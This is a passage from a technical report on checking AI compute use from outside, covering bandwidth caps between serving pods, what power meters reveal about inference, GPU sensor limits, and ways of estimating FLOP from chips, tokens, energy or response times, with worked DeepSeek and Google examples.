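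Training traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 GB/s, compared with about 10 kB/s for text inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, eight times the earlier example. A low-communication training method cut total traffic about 100-fold, but its bursts still reached 150 to 200 MB/s, so their monitor detected it. Loading a model for inference also exceeded the limit and would need an exception or a separate approval process.

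Image generation came much closer to the limit. It peaked at about 700 KB/s with only one request every two seconds, so a busier image service would probably exceed 1 MB/s. Text generation could also exceed the limit on a larger system. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a 72-GPU unit running DeepSeek-R1. They put the gradient traffic for training that model at around 100 GB/s, so the limit could be raised substantially and still be far below training traffic.

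The paper describes a prototype and lists many caveats. The monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines, so the operator could trivially falsify its data. It samples only every 15 seconds and does not cover every network link. The models and the cluster were small. The limit may not stop reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference.

The researchers ran the text model on a single server, so their experiment did not test inference split across servers, as in disaggregated serving. They also neither used nor considered "inference optimizations like KV caching". They presumably mean reusing the cache between requests or moving it between machines, since vLLM always keeps a KV cache within a request. The 10 kB/s of network traffic therefore includes requests and answers but no KV cache.

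### Where the boundary falls

Suppose that in the running example, prefill runs at 8,000 tokens per second on two H200s, decode runs on other machines, and the capped link lies between them. Sending the KV cache alone would then take 2.6 GB/s, about as much as Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured for training. Under their limit, the cache of a single 1,000-token prompt would take five and a half minutes to arrive. If both phases are on the same side of the link, only text has to cross it.

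| What crosses the link | Source | Traffic | Relative to 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache, 16-bit | Calculated | 2.6 GB/s | 2,600 × |
| KV cache, compressed to 2% | Calculated | 52 MB/s | 52 × |
| Prompt text, 17 bits per token | Calculated | 17 KB/s | 0.02 × |
| Training on four A100s | Measured | 2 to 3 GB/s | 2,000 to 3,000 × |
| Text inference on one server | Measured | about 10 kB/s | 0.01 × |

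The second row uses a figure from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). At a million tokens of text, this model family's KV cache is about 2% as large as that of a standard design with eight KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit numbers, which are the settings of Llama-3.1-70B. The saving may be smaller for shorter texts, but even the full reduction leaves the traffic 52 times above the limit.

Newer models also need less arithmetic per prompt token, which lets them produce cache faster. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that shares cache entries across layers and stores them in 4 bits. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. Ignoring attention, it could process about 70,000 prompt tokens with the arithmetic that Llama-3.1-70B needs for 8,000. If its cache per token were also 2% of Llama's, the traffic would be about 460 MB/s. Compression therefore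 brings KV traffic closer to the limit, but the traffic remains far above it.

These figures don't refute the proposal, because it already calls for pods large enough to run inference efficiently. Drawing the boundary around whole serving units addresses the problem, since each pod then contains its own prefill machines, decode machines and experts. The experiment supports a limit only at such a boundary. The same limit between individual servers would block ordinary disaggregated serving, and an alarm set at 1 MB/s there would flag it as possible training.

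Another solution might be to limit each direction of a link separately, because KV cache flows mainly from prefill to decode, whereas training pods have to both send and receive gradients. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests such limits, though for text rather than KV cache. A link that was fast in only one direction could carry the KV cache, but the experiment didn't test that arrangement. The verifier might also have to record the link's traffic to be sure that it is only KV cache.

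Even with whole units inside the boundary, prefix caching can increase text traffic. A pod of 128 H200s could hold 64 copies of the running example. If each copy computes 8,000 prompt tokens per second, text traffic is 1.1 MB/s. In the coding-agent logs, 95.7% of the input came from the cache, so a pod with that hit rate would accept 23 times as many input tokens as it computes. If software outside the pod resent the whole history with each request, text traffic would reach 25 MB/s, nearly twice the 13 MB/s that the proposal assumes for low-communication training. Keeping the history inside the pod and sending only the new text would reduce the traffic to about 1.1 MB/s.

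### The cost of keeping serving units whole

An operator with capped pods has less freedom to balance prefill against decode. If prefill runs at 8,000 tokens per second and decode at 6,500, prompts of 1,000 tokens with answers of 200 need about four pairs of H200s in prefill for every pair in decode. With answers of 1,000 tokens, decode needs slightly more GPUs than prefill. Mitra and colleagues found that a fixed ratio of 3.5 prefill GPUs to one decode GPU worked well for DeepSeek-R1 when users could tolerate slow answers, but performed worse as the required speed rose. A ratio of 0.5 performed worse as the required speed fell. A large pod should lose little if its GPUs are identical, because they can switch roles, but a small pod has fewer ratios to choose from.

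Operators would also find it harder to use different chips for the two phases. *Prefill-as-a-Service* examines a design in which a cluster of 32 H200s processes long prompts and sends the KV cache to a separate cluster of 64 H20s, which have much less arithmetic capacity. Throughput was 54% higher than with 96 H20s, or about 15% higher at equal cost. These results come from a model based on measured speeds, not from a full deployment. The link between the clusters carried an average of 13 gigabits (1.6 GB) per second, even though the language model was a hybrid with a small cache. A 1 MB/s cap would rule this design out unless both kinds of chip were in the same pod.

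Changing models becomes slower too. Transferring Llama-3.1-70B's weights to a pod at 1 MB/s would take 39 hours. An operator with hundreds of models would have to keep in each pod the weights it might need there, or wait for the next period of full-speed access.

The cap also prevents pods from sharing KV cache. Qin and colleagues simulated caches of different sizes on a one-hour sample of Kimi's traffic. The hit rate rose from 34% with a cache of about 0.5 million tokens to 55% with one of 26 million, and hardly increased beyond that. A service limited to the smaller cache would have to process 66% of the input from scratch instead of 45%, which is about 47% more.

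A large pod would avoid most of that loss. In the running example, 26 million tokens take 8.4 TB, and a pod of 128 H200s has 7.2 TB of cache space in GPU memory alone, although active requests need part of it. The whole service has more traffic than the sample, but each pod only needs the caches of its own users, as long as their follow-up messages return to it. But an overloaded pod can't pass a conversation's cache to an idle pod. Sending the cache of an 8,000-token conversation at 1 MB/s would take 44 minutes, so the idle pod would recompute it instead, which would take about a second on two H200s.

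Larger pods reduce all of these drawbacks but allow larger training runs inside the pod, which the cap does not prevent. At an MFU of 40%, 128 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, less than 2% of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the former US reporting rule. A pod of 1,024 would reach 13%.

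## Power draw: what a meter shows of a serving engine

A network tap misses any work that stays inside one server. A power meter registers that work too, because every operation uses electricity. But an outsider can learn little from the meter about the computation in a busy serving engine, because the GPU's power draw hardly follows it.

### Prefill and decode on a meter

A GPU usually draws more power in prefill than in decode, because prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy while decode mostly waits for memory. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts prefill at 80 to 90% of a GPU's rated power and decode at 40 to 60%. For an H200, which has a 700-watt limit, that would be 560 to 630 watts in prefill and 280 to 420 watts in decode. The gap narrows as the decode batch grows, because each step involves more arithmetic.

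Continuous batching mixes the prefill and decode phases. *AGFT* (Ye, Zhang and Tang, 2025) compared it with static batching by serving Llama-2-7B on one NVIDIA A800 at the same request rate. With static batching, power moved between about 280 and 325 watts during prefill, then held steady at about 300 watts during decode. Because these levels overlapped, an observer would have to recognise decode by its steadiness. With continuous batching, power fluctuated constantly between about 270 and 325 watts, and the phases were no longer recognisable. This is one comparison with a small model on one card, but continuous batching mixes the phases on other models and hardware too.

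Average power also responded weakly to large changes in the workload. When Ye and colleagues sent five times as many concurrent requests, power rose by 25%, from 193 to 241 watts. When they drew the prompts from 5 templates instead of 500, so that the engine could reuse much more of its prefix cache, power fell by 5%, from 193 to 184 watts. Shewale and colleagues saw a similarly small drop, about 9%, when prompts shared long openings.

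An operator can also reduce power draw for the same work by lowering the chip's clock speed. *PowerSlider* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that prefill slows down almost in proportion to the clock, while decode keeps its throughput until the clock falls to about 57% of its normal speed. AGFT, a program that adjusts the clock during serving, cut GPU energy use by 44.3%, but increased the time to first token by 9.3% and the time between later tokens by 7.1%.

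### LLM-PowerTrace

The LLM-PowerTrace dataset, which Wang and colleagues described in October 2026, links power readings to known settings. It covers 405 serving runs and 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. Each run includes ten power readings per second for every GPU. The serving runs used vLLM on A100, H100 and H200 GPUs with models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and each series of runs varied one setting.

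Wang and colleagues measured the energy used in fine-tuning on H200s with QLoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights on top of a 4-bit model. The energy of a training step was almost perfectly linear in its calculated FLOP (R² = 0.992). However, the fitted coefficients apply only to that method and GPU, and QLoRA used more energy per token than full fine-tuning.

The energy a serving engine uses per output token depends on how many requests it handles at once. Going from 1 to 256 concurrent requests cut this energy by a factor of 17 to 72, depending on the model and GPU. Averaged over six Qwen3 models and three types of GPU, it fell from 3.9 to 0.088 joules, while power rose by only about half, from 373 to 573 watts. The token rate is power divided by energy per token, so it rose roughly 70-fold.

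A GPU's power draw stops rising when it reaches the chip's limit, which is 400 watts for the A100 and 700 watts for the H100 and H200. The chip then lowers its clock speed to stay within the limit. With a large model, even one request can bring the GPU close to that limit. Running Qwen3-32B, one A100 drew about 350 watts with one request in flight and 400 watts with 256.

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern from another laboratory, which ran Llama 3 70B on a server with four H100s. Under sustained load, power levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at about 25 prompts per second. In tests with 1,000 prompts each, the server's token rate kept rising as the request rate increased well beyond that level.

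Other settings in LLM-PowerTrace changed energy and power by different amounts. The table gives the median energy saving and the average change in power across several models and GPUs.

| Change from 16-bit numbers | Energy per output token | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 30% lower | 576 to 533 W |
| 4-bit weights | 39% lower | 576 to 505 W |
| 8-bit KV cache | about 3% lower | 574 to 559 W |

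Quantised weights save energy mainly because each step takes less time. H100s and H200s drew up to 20% less power with quantised weights, but A100s drew up to 15% more. The A100 has no arithmetic units for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so vLLM uses weight-only quantisation on that chip.

Mixture-of-experts models are another reason that energy use doesn't reliably indicate the amount of arithmetic. With 32 concurrent requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 0.29 joules per output token, about twice the 0.14 used by the dense Qwen3-8B, even though its roughly 3 billion active parameters require less than half as much arithmetic per token. This is probably because different requests select different experts. If 32 tokens each pick 8 of 128 experts at random, a step has to read about 87% of the experts in each layer.

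How requests arrive affects the power trace more than any other factor in the dataset. Wang and colleagues replayed two stretches of BurstGPT, a record of real requests to a chat service, with Qwen3-32B on two H200s. Under steady traffic, both GPUs stayed near their limit almost all the time. Under bursty traffic, their combined power switched between about 280 and 1,100 watts, and the fastest second-to-second changes were 738 watts per second, compared with 35 under steady traffic.

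Sparse traffic also raises the energy per token, because an idle GPU still draws power. When Wang and colleagues raised the arrival rate from 0.25 to 8 requests per second on H200s, energy per token fell from 4.9 to 0.28 joules.

### A formula for power under load

Wang and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the power of each GPU from the requests in flight. For 16-bit numbers and an unrestricted clock, it is

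GPU power = idle power + power scale × 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

z = θ + 0.60 ln(N ÷ 8) + 0.75 ln(n ÷ 32) + 0.14 [ln(n ÷ 32)]² + 0.44 ln(L ÷ 512)

Here N is the number of active parameters per GPU in billions, n is the number of requests in flight, and L is the average length of the text each request holds during decode. The idle power, the power scale and θ depend on the type of GPU. For the H200 they are 121 watts, 604 watts and 1.47. The fraction 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)) rises steeply at first and flattens as it approaches 1, so a larger model, more requests or longer texts all raise the power draw towards the same maximum. With no request in flight, the GPU draws only its idle power. On H100s and H200s, 8-bit weights lower z by 0.81 and 4-bit weights by 0.92. An 8-bit KV cache multiplies the power scale by 0.967, and a lower clock speed reduces it further.

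In the running example, each H200 holds 35.3 billion parameters and requests average 2,000 tokens. With one request, z is about 2.0, so each GPU uses 88% of its power scale and draws about 655 watts. The table compares the formula's results for both GPUs with the ideal token rates from the discussion of batching.

| Requests in flight | Output tokens/s | Power, both GPUs | Energy per output token |
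|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | about 1,310 W | 19 J |
| 41 | about 2,300 | about 1,400 W | 0.6 J |
| 171 | about 6,500 | 1,400 W (limit) | 0.2 J |

The token rate rises 96-fold while power rises 7%. Someone who measures only power therefore can't calculate the token rate without knowing how many requests the GPU is processing at once. A GPU at 90% of its power limit could be serving one user or dozens. The same problem affects any estimate of energy per query that starts from a GPU's power and assumes a batch size.

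Wang and colleagues built the formula to predict power from a known load, and it does this well. Across the 253 runs used for fitting, the median error in average power was 2.7%. For groups of runs not used for fitting, it ranged from 1.3 to 6.1%. For replayed BurstGPT traffic, predicted and measured second-by-second power had a median correlation of 0.83.

The formula is least accurate for models split across several GPUs, whose power it tends to overestimate. Its estimates for Llama-3.1-70B under constant load were 10.4% too high on average, so the real figures in the running example may be lower than those in the table. It can also give up to 725 watts for a fully loaded H200, which is above the chip's limit, so the last row of the table is capped. All the coefficients apply to vLLM on the tested GPUs.

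### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Disaggregated serving removes the mixture of phases, so power becomes more informative on some of the machines. Yan, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference*, served Qwen3-32B with SGLang on H200s, with each GPU doing only prefill or only decode. They describe the power of each GPU as a straight line with a cap:

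GPU power = the smaller of (base power + slope × load) and saturated power

Load is the GPU's request rate as a share of the most it could handle. The fitted values are:

| | Base power | Slope | Saturated power | Load at which power stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill GPU | 133 W | 566 W | 692 W | 99% |
| Decode GPU | 448 W | 458 W | 678 W | 50% |

Prefill and decode GPUs draw almost the same power at full load, but their power varies with load very differently below that. A decode GPU reaches its maximum power at half its capacity, so an observer can't tell from a meter whether it is half full or full. A prefill GPU's power keeps rising almost until full load. By the formula, a prefill GPU drawing 416 watts is at half its capacity.

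An outsider can also use that reading to estimate the GPU's arithmetic rate. Yan and colleagues found that prefill reached 67% of the H200's peak rate at full capacity, so half load corresponds to about 330 teraFLOP/s. The estimate would also exclude prompt tokens that come from a cache. But the outsider has to know that the GPU does only prefill, and the calibration covers one model at 16 bits. An operator who changed the clock speed would invalidate the calibration.

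Yan and colleagues tested the model on fixed-length requests and on samples from two production services, and its average error in total GPU power was 2.3 to 2.7%. Wang and colleagues, two of whom are also on Yan's team, report errors of 2.2 to 2.4% over 24 arrangements of machines per workload. They fitted the formula to some of the same measurements, so these figures show how well it fits the data rather than how well it predicts new cases.

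Power draw depends on the number of GPUs in use as well as the load. In one test, three prefill GPUs and two decode GPUs handled 3.1 requests per second. Removing one decode GPU cut total power by about 560 watts without reducing throughput, and the median time between tokens rose only from 23 to 28 milliseconds.

### The batch-turnover period

Serving can also produce a regular pattern in metered power. If many requests start together and have answers of the same length, they finish together too. The engine then replaces them with a new group and runs prefill, and power briefly rises or dips before the next long stretch of decode. Wang and colleagues call the time between replacements the batch-turnover period, which is close to the time one request takes.

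The tests kept 32 requests in flight and forced every answer to be 512 tokens long. The period for Qwen3-32B was 11.1 seconds on one H200, 6.5 on two and 4.2 on four. An observer who knew the answer length could estimate the time per decode step, which was about 22 milliseconds on one GPU. In the running example, a full batch with 200-token answers would be replaced about every 5.3 seconds, plus prefill time.

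The cycle in power draw depends on the hardware and the precision of the weights. Four A100s running Qwen3-14B drew about 1,150 watts during decode, with spikes of about 400 watts at each turnover, while four H100s or H200s showed only small ripples. On a single H100, 4-bit weights shortened the period from 6.9 to 4.6 seconds and almost removed the dips.

Ordinary traffic should make the rhythm harder to see, because answers differ in length and requests arrive at different times. In the steady BurstGPT replay, the power trace was nearly flat, with only a few brief dips. A regular pulse is more likely when a program sends batches of similar requests, and it could resemble the pulse from the repeated steps of training.

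### From one server to a whole site

In March 2026, Wilkins and colleagues built a different model to help utilities and data-centre planners estimate demand before a site exists. It predicts a server's power from the number of active requests and the change in that number. An increase usually means the server has just started prefill for a new prompt.

For each combination of GPU, language model and number of GPUs, the researchers sorted measured power readings into 8 to 12 typical levels. They then trained a small neural network to predict the level from the pattern of requests. To generate a new power trace, the method simulates when requests start and finish, predicts the power level at each moment, and draws a value near that level.

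For Llama-3.1-70B on A100s, the power model's error in total energy was 6%. Assigning a fixed power to each phase gave an error of 14%, and assuming rated power at all times overestimated energy by 244%. The power model's error was below 5% for most dense language models, but about 11% for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which are mixtures of experts. Expert selection changes power draw in ways that the request count doesn't measure.

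This model needs new measurements and training for each configuration, whereas Wang and colleagues' formula uses mostly the same coefficients for all of them. Both start from the number of active requests, which an outsider can't see on a meter.

Power draw varies less, relative to its average, across a whole site than on a single server. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a day at a site with 240 servers, each using eight A100s to run Llama-3.1-70B. Each server received requests based on a Microsoft Azure trace, shifted by a random amount of time. The coefficient of variation of power draw, which is the standard deviation divided by the average, was 0.583 for a single server and 0.127 for the site. If the servers had varied independently, the site's figure would have been 0.583 ÷ √240, or about 0.04. The remaining variation probably comes from the daily cycle of demand, which was still the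 main pattern in the site's power draw. Bursts of requests that hit many servers at once would make the total vary more.

A site-wide meter therefore hides the phases and rhythms of individual servers, but its reading may still track how many are busy. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a one-megawatt site with 284 servers, based on their own measurements. When the share of servers in use rose from 20 to 80%, average power rose from 0.26 to 0.66 megawatts and completed requests rose from 3,430 to 14,010 per second. Energy per request fell only from 76 to 47 joules, so power was a much better guide to the workload than on a single GPU.

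That result depends on how the simulated operator distributes requests. Each server takes up to 50 or 100 requests per second before another one starts, so all busy servers carry similar loads. Spreading the same requests thinly over all the servers would use more power. A meter at a real site would also measure the power used by cooling and other equipment. Wilkins and colleagues add 30% for this equipment, and one kilowatt per server for everything except the GPUs.

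### Limits of the sensors on the GPU

An operator or cloud provider usually gets power readings from the GPU's own sensor. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these sensors on more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. On the H100, the default reading is an average over the last second, while the "instant" reading covers only 25 milliseconds out of every 100. A full decode step in the running example takes 26 milliseconds, so instant readings would cover about one step in four.

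Faster polling doesn't help, because NVIDIA's GPUs produce a new value only about ten times a second, as *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that power values on AMD's MI250X are running averages that smooth out short spikes. The serving traces in LLM-PowerTrace also use a smoothed reading, so they understate peaks shorter than a second.

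Yang and colleagues measured the resulting error by running an A100 under a load that switched between high and low power about every 100 milliseconds. The energy calculated from the readings varied with a standard deviation of up to 30%. They reduced this to below 5% by inserting short pauses so that the sensor caught different parts of the cycle. Many GPUs also have a counter that adds up energy use over time. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) relies on this counter because one-second averages can't resolve short decode periods or small batches.

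Even at constant power, the sensors are slightly inaccurate. NVIDIA's documentation gave an accuracy of 5 watts, but Yang and colleagues found errors of about 5%, or 35 watts at the H100's power limit. The error is nearly proportional on any one GPU, so comparisons between two workloads on the same card remain reliable, but comparisons between cards are less reliable. In the running example, a 5% error is enough to hide the batch size, because a reading of 1,350 watts for the two GPUs would be consistent with any number of requests from 1 to 171.

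## Estimating computation from chips, tokens, energy or response times

Any outside estimate of computation depends on something the outsider can't see. These estimates usually start from the number of chips or tokens, the energy used, or the response time.

### Four estimators and their hidden quantities

An estimate from chips multiplies four numbers:

FLOP = chips × seconds × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

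An inspector can count the chips and read their peak rate from data sheets, but has to guess the utilisation, which here means MFU. A common guess is 40%, the usual target for training. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, use 40% for inference as well, based on published measurements of prefill. They apply it only where arithmetic is the limit and treat memory-bound decode separately. In the running example, applying 40% to all chip time would give an estimate that is nearly right with 171 requests in flight, when MFU is 46%, but about 80 times too high with one request, when MFU is 0.5%.

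The second method starts from tokens:

FLOP = [input tokens × (1 − hit rate) + output tokens × drafting factor] × 2 × active parameters + attention

The drafting factor is the work per output token relative to ordinary decoding, which was 1.8 in the earlier example of speculative decoding. The output count has to include any reasoning tokens that the service generates but does not show.

An estimate from energy first works out the number of tokens:

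FLOP = energy ÷ overhead ÷ energy per token × FLOP per token

Overhead is the metered energy divided by the energy of the GPUs alone. Energy per token depends mainly on the batch size.

Response time is the only one of the four starting points that any customer can measure directly:

FLOP = response time × GPUs × peak FLOP per second × utilisation ÷ requests in flight

The customer has to guess the number and type of GPUs, their utilisation and how many other users share them. The customer also has to subtract time spent in a queue from the response time.

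The table shows how far a wrong guess can shift each estimate in the running example.

| Starting point | Main hidden quantity | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Utilisation, from 0.5 to 46% | 96× |
| Tokens | Hit rate, for a 10,000-token prompt with 9,000 tokens cached | 6× |
| Energy | Batch size, which changes energy per token from 19 to 0.2 J | about 90× |
| Response time | Requests in flight, from 1 to 171 | 171× |

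Response time can even be misleading, because a slower answer can use less energy for the same arithmetic. The request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer takes about 3 seconds and 3,800 joules at the ideal limits if it has the two H200s to itself. If 171 such requests are always in flight, each takes about 16 seconds, because the GPUs also have to run prefill for the other prompts. Each request then uses only about 135 joules, almost 30 times less.

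### One day of serving at DeepSeek

Outsiders can rarely check such estimates, because operators seldom publish both their chip count and their token count. DeepSeek published both in March 2025, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces its account. The figures cover all requests to the V3 and R1 models through the company's website, app and API during the 24 hours from noon Beijing time on 27 February.

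On average, the service occupied 226.75 servers with eight H800 GPUs each, or 1,814 GPUs. It received 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of which came from the cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. The models have 37 billion active parameters, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528 inference benchmarks*, so each token needs about 74 billion FLOP.

Counting all 776 billion tokens gives 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Excluding cached tokens leaves 434 billion, or 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The H800's peak 16-bit throughput is 989 teraFLOP/s, the same as the H200's, so the 1,814 GPUs could have performed at most 1.55 × 10^23 FLOP in a day. The lower estimate is 21% of that maximum.

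| Method | FLOP in the day | Relative to the lower count |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, without cached input | 3.2 × 10^22 | 1 |
| Tokens, all | 5.7 × 10^22 | 1.8× |
| Average number of chips, 40% utilisation | 6.2 × 10^22 | 1.9× |
| Peak number of chips, 40% utilisation | 7.6 × 10^22 | 2.4× |

The second and third rows differ by only 8%, but both figures are nearly twice the lower count, for unrelated reasons. An outsider who knew the chip count and the total number of tokens, but not the hit rate, could mistake this agreement for confirmation that 40% was a good guess. Agreement between two estimators is therefore weak evidence unless the outsider knows the hidden quantity in at least one of them.

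The last row shows the result when the outsider can count only the servers in use at peak load. DeepSeek's service peaked at 278 servers, but the company moves some of them to research and training at night.

The average of 21% also combines very different levels of utilisation in prefill and decode. DeepSeek runs the two on separate servers and reports throughput of 73,700 input tokens per second per prefill server, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens per second per decode server. Dividing the day's tokens by these rates gives about 95 prefill servers and 131 decode servers, which together match the reported average number of servers. These counts imply utilisation of about 30% in prefill and 14% in decode. A change in the length of answers would therefore change the average, even if the software stayed the same.

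Benchmarks give higher figures. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second per server for DeepSeek's model on 96 H100s, with 2,000-token prompts. If no input came from a cache, these rates correspond to 49% of the 16-bit peak in prefill and 21% in decode. The production service had longer texts and a load that varied over the day, so an estimate based on benchmark utilisation would probably overstate how much a real fleet computes.

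### What the DeepSeek calculation leaves out

Attention is the largest omission. On average, the GPUs had to compare each new output token with 4,989 earlier ones. DeepSeek's models have 61 layers with 128 attention heads each and store keys and values in compressed form. Ordinary attention would take about 25 billion FLOP per output token at these sizes. DeepSeek's published decode program instead works directly on the compressed cache, which takes about 85 billion, more than the computation with the model's weights. Decode attention therefore adds 0.4 × 10^22 FLOP if one counts the operations in the standard formula, or 1.4 × 10^22 if one counts those the chips perform. Prefill attention adds more, but calculating it requires the lengths of the prompts.

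The estimate also depends on which peak rate is used. DeepSeek ran its matrix multiplications at 8 bits and the core of attention at 16. The H800's 8-bit peak is twice its 16-bit peak, so the 21% utilisation becomes about 10% when measured against it. An outsider who assumed 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would get 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly four times the lower count.

The models can also predict several tokens ahead, and DeepSeek gives no figure for rejected drafts, which would add to the total. The lower count is still useful despite these corrections. Including decode attention raises it to between 3.6 and 4.6 × 10^22, which is still below the estimate from chips at 40%.

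An outsider who divided DeepSeek's revenue by R1's list prices would have underestimated the number of tokens that day. At those prices, the tokens would have brought in $562,027, but DeepSeek says its actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 was cheaper, the website and app were free, and prices fell at night.

### Google's measurement of energy per prompt

Many published figures on AI's electricity use give the energy of one query. To calculate computation from such a figure, an outsider needs the number of tokens in the query and the energy per token. The figure also depends on which equipment it covers.

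Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured a production service from the inside. They identified every model behind Google's Gemini assistant, including small ones that rank answers or route prompts, and matched the models to the machines that ran them. For each machine they used power readings from its power supply:

total energy = sum over machines of (power × time allocated to the model × PUE)

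Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. Google's was about 1.1. The total includes host processors and machines kept idle in case demand rises, but excludes training, users' devices and the external network.

Elsworth and colleagues report that the median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.10 Wh under the narrower boundary common in benchmarks, which mainly covers active AI chips. They also report that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 within a year, so an outsider still using the older figure would have overestimated the energy of the same number of prompts by that factor.

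Even an accurate energy figure doesn't determine the amount of computation. Suppose a prompt on the running example's GPUs used 0.10 Wh, or 360 joules, all of it in decode. That would be enough for 19 output tokens with one request in flight, or about 1,700 with 171 requests in flight. Google's chips and models are different, but the calculation would still require knowing the number of requests in flight.

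Outside estimates of energy per prompt vary widely. Elsworth and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a GPT-3.5 prompt and a 2025 estimate of 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt. Both were based on hardware specifications and assumptions about text length, and the 2025 estimate assumed newer chips and about 100 billion active parameters. Direct measurements also vary. Llama 3.1 70B, the model in the running example, handled about 580 prompts per kilowatt-hour in one benchmark and about 3,600 in another.

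### Measured serving energy in 2026

Batch size could explain much of that sixfold difference, since some benchmarks run only one request at a time. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) tested seven configurations of four models on a server with eight H100s, replaying the same prompts and answer lengths one request at a time. Energy per output token was on average 6.6 times as high as under a full load, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times, because throughput fell by a factor of 11 but power by a factor of only 1.5. A dense 70-billion-parameter model used 33 joules per token, compared with the 19 joules calculated for the running example on two H200s.

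Their main experiment covered 86 downloadable models on seven benchmarks and six kinds of hardware, from a desktop graphics card to the eight-GPU server. They ran the models in vLLM and sent enough requests to keep some waiting in a queue. They then added up the power readings from the GPUs' sensors, leaving out the start and end of each run, when the load was lower.

Token counts predict energy poorly across models. When Yang and Armour compared pairs of configurations, the one that generated more tokens used less energy in 18 to 24% of the pairs. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated almost the same number of tokens, but their energy use differed by a factor of 23.

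Energy per token also rose as a model's answers got longer. When Yang and Armour let four models write very long answers, energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times as high for the last tokens as for the first 8,000. Longer texts took up more of the KV cache, so the number of requests processed at once fell to between 19 and 37% of its initial level, while power stayed at 78 to 94%. An estimate based on short answers would therefore overstate the number of tokens produced with a given amount of energy when the answers are long.

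Many of the models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, and turning it on increased energy use by a factor of 3.7 on average, with the same weights, hardware and questions. If a service neither shows the reasoning nor bills for it, a customer who counts tokens will miss most of the computation.

In *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate energy from a model's design instead of measuring each model. Their formula has separate terms for prefill, for reading the KV cache and for the rest of the work on each new token. Across 13 dense models on H100s, it had an average error of 12% without being fitted to individual models. But it does not include batch size, so an outsider would still need to know how the engine groups requests.

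They also used the formula to compare ordinary requests with those of AI agents, which have much longer inputs. An agent's request took 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Prefix caching removed 93% of the prefill energy, but the agent's request still took 4.8 times as much, because decode reads the long KV cache at every step. The token formula leaves cached tokens out of the computation done with the weights, but an outsider still has to include them when estimating energy.

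### Why a typical query is a poor basis for a total

Multiplying the figure for a typical query by the number of queries doesn't give the total, even if the figure is correct. Google's figure is a median, and a few very large requests raise the mean far above it.

Garland and Heneghan estimated the size of this effect with a model of requests to large commercial services. It simulates six kinds of task on servers with eight H200s, using four designs based on published models. For each request, it calculates how long prefill and decode would take and multiplies that time by 70% of the server's maximum power. It then adds allowances for cooling, networking and spare capacity. The predicted throughput was within a factor of two for 12 of the 13 public benchmark results that were not used to fit the model.

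The median request used 0.297 Wh, close to Google's figure, but the mean was 0.797 Wh. Ordinary chat requests averaged 0.261 Wh, while requests to solve hard problems averaged 5.464 Wh. The top 10% of requests used 58% of the energy.

The second problem is that one visible prompt can start several calls to a model, for example when an agent searches for documents. Garland and Heneghan modelled three scenarios for a university with 20,000 students. The table compares two of the scenarios with the result of multiplying visible prompts by the median.

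| | 2026, observed use | 2030, heavy use of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible prompts per year | 17.2 million | 64.6 million |
| Calls to a model per year | 19.4 million | 140 million |
| Visible prompts × median energy | 5.1 MWh | 19 MWh |
| Modelled energy | 17.3 MWh | 287 MWh |
| Share missed | 70% | 93% |

Using the mean and counting every call helps, but in the 2030 scenario it still gives only 39% of the modelled energy, because agents' calls are larger than average. The exact shares depend on the assumed mix of tasks, which Garland and Heneghan describe as illustrative. Their formula also counts prefill time for every input token, so with the cache hit rates seen in coding agents, the energy of the 2030 scenario could be considerably lower. Regardless of these details, the median and the mean would differ in any workload with a few very large requests.

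To estimate a service's total FLOP from a sample of requests, an outsider needs the mean FLOP per request for each kind of request and the number of requests of that kind. A customer can't see either figure for the whole service.

### Estimating energy from response times

Outsiders often have no power readings for closed models and have to start from response speed. Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) did this for 30 models in *How Hungry is AI?*. They combined public performance data for commercial APIs with a statistical guess at the hardware behind each one, then applied regional factors for the data centres' environmental impact. They estimated that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 used the most energy, at more than 33 Wh per long prompt, over 70 times as much as GPT-4.1 nano.

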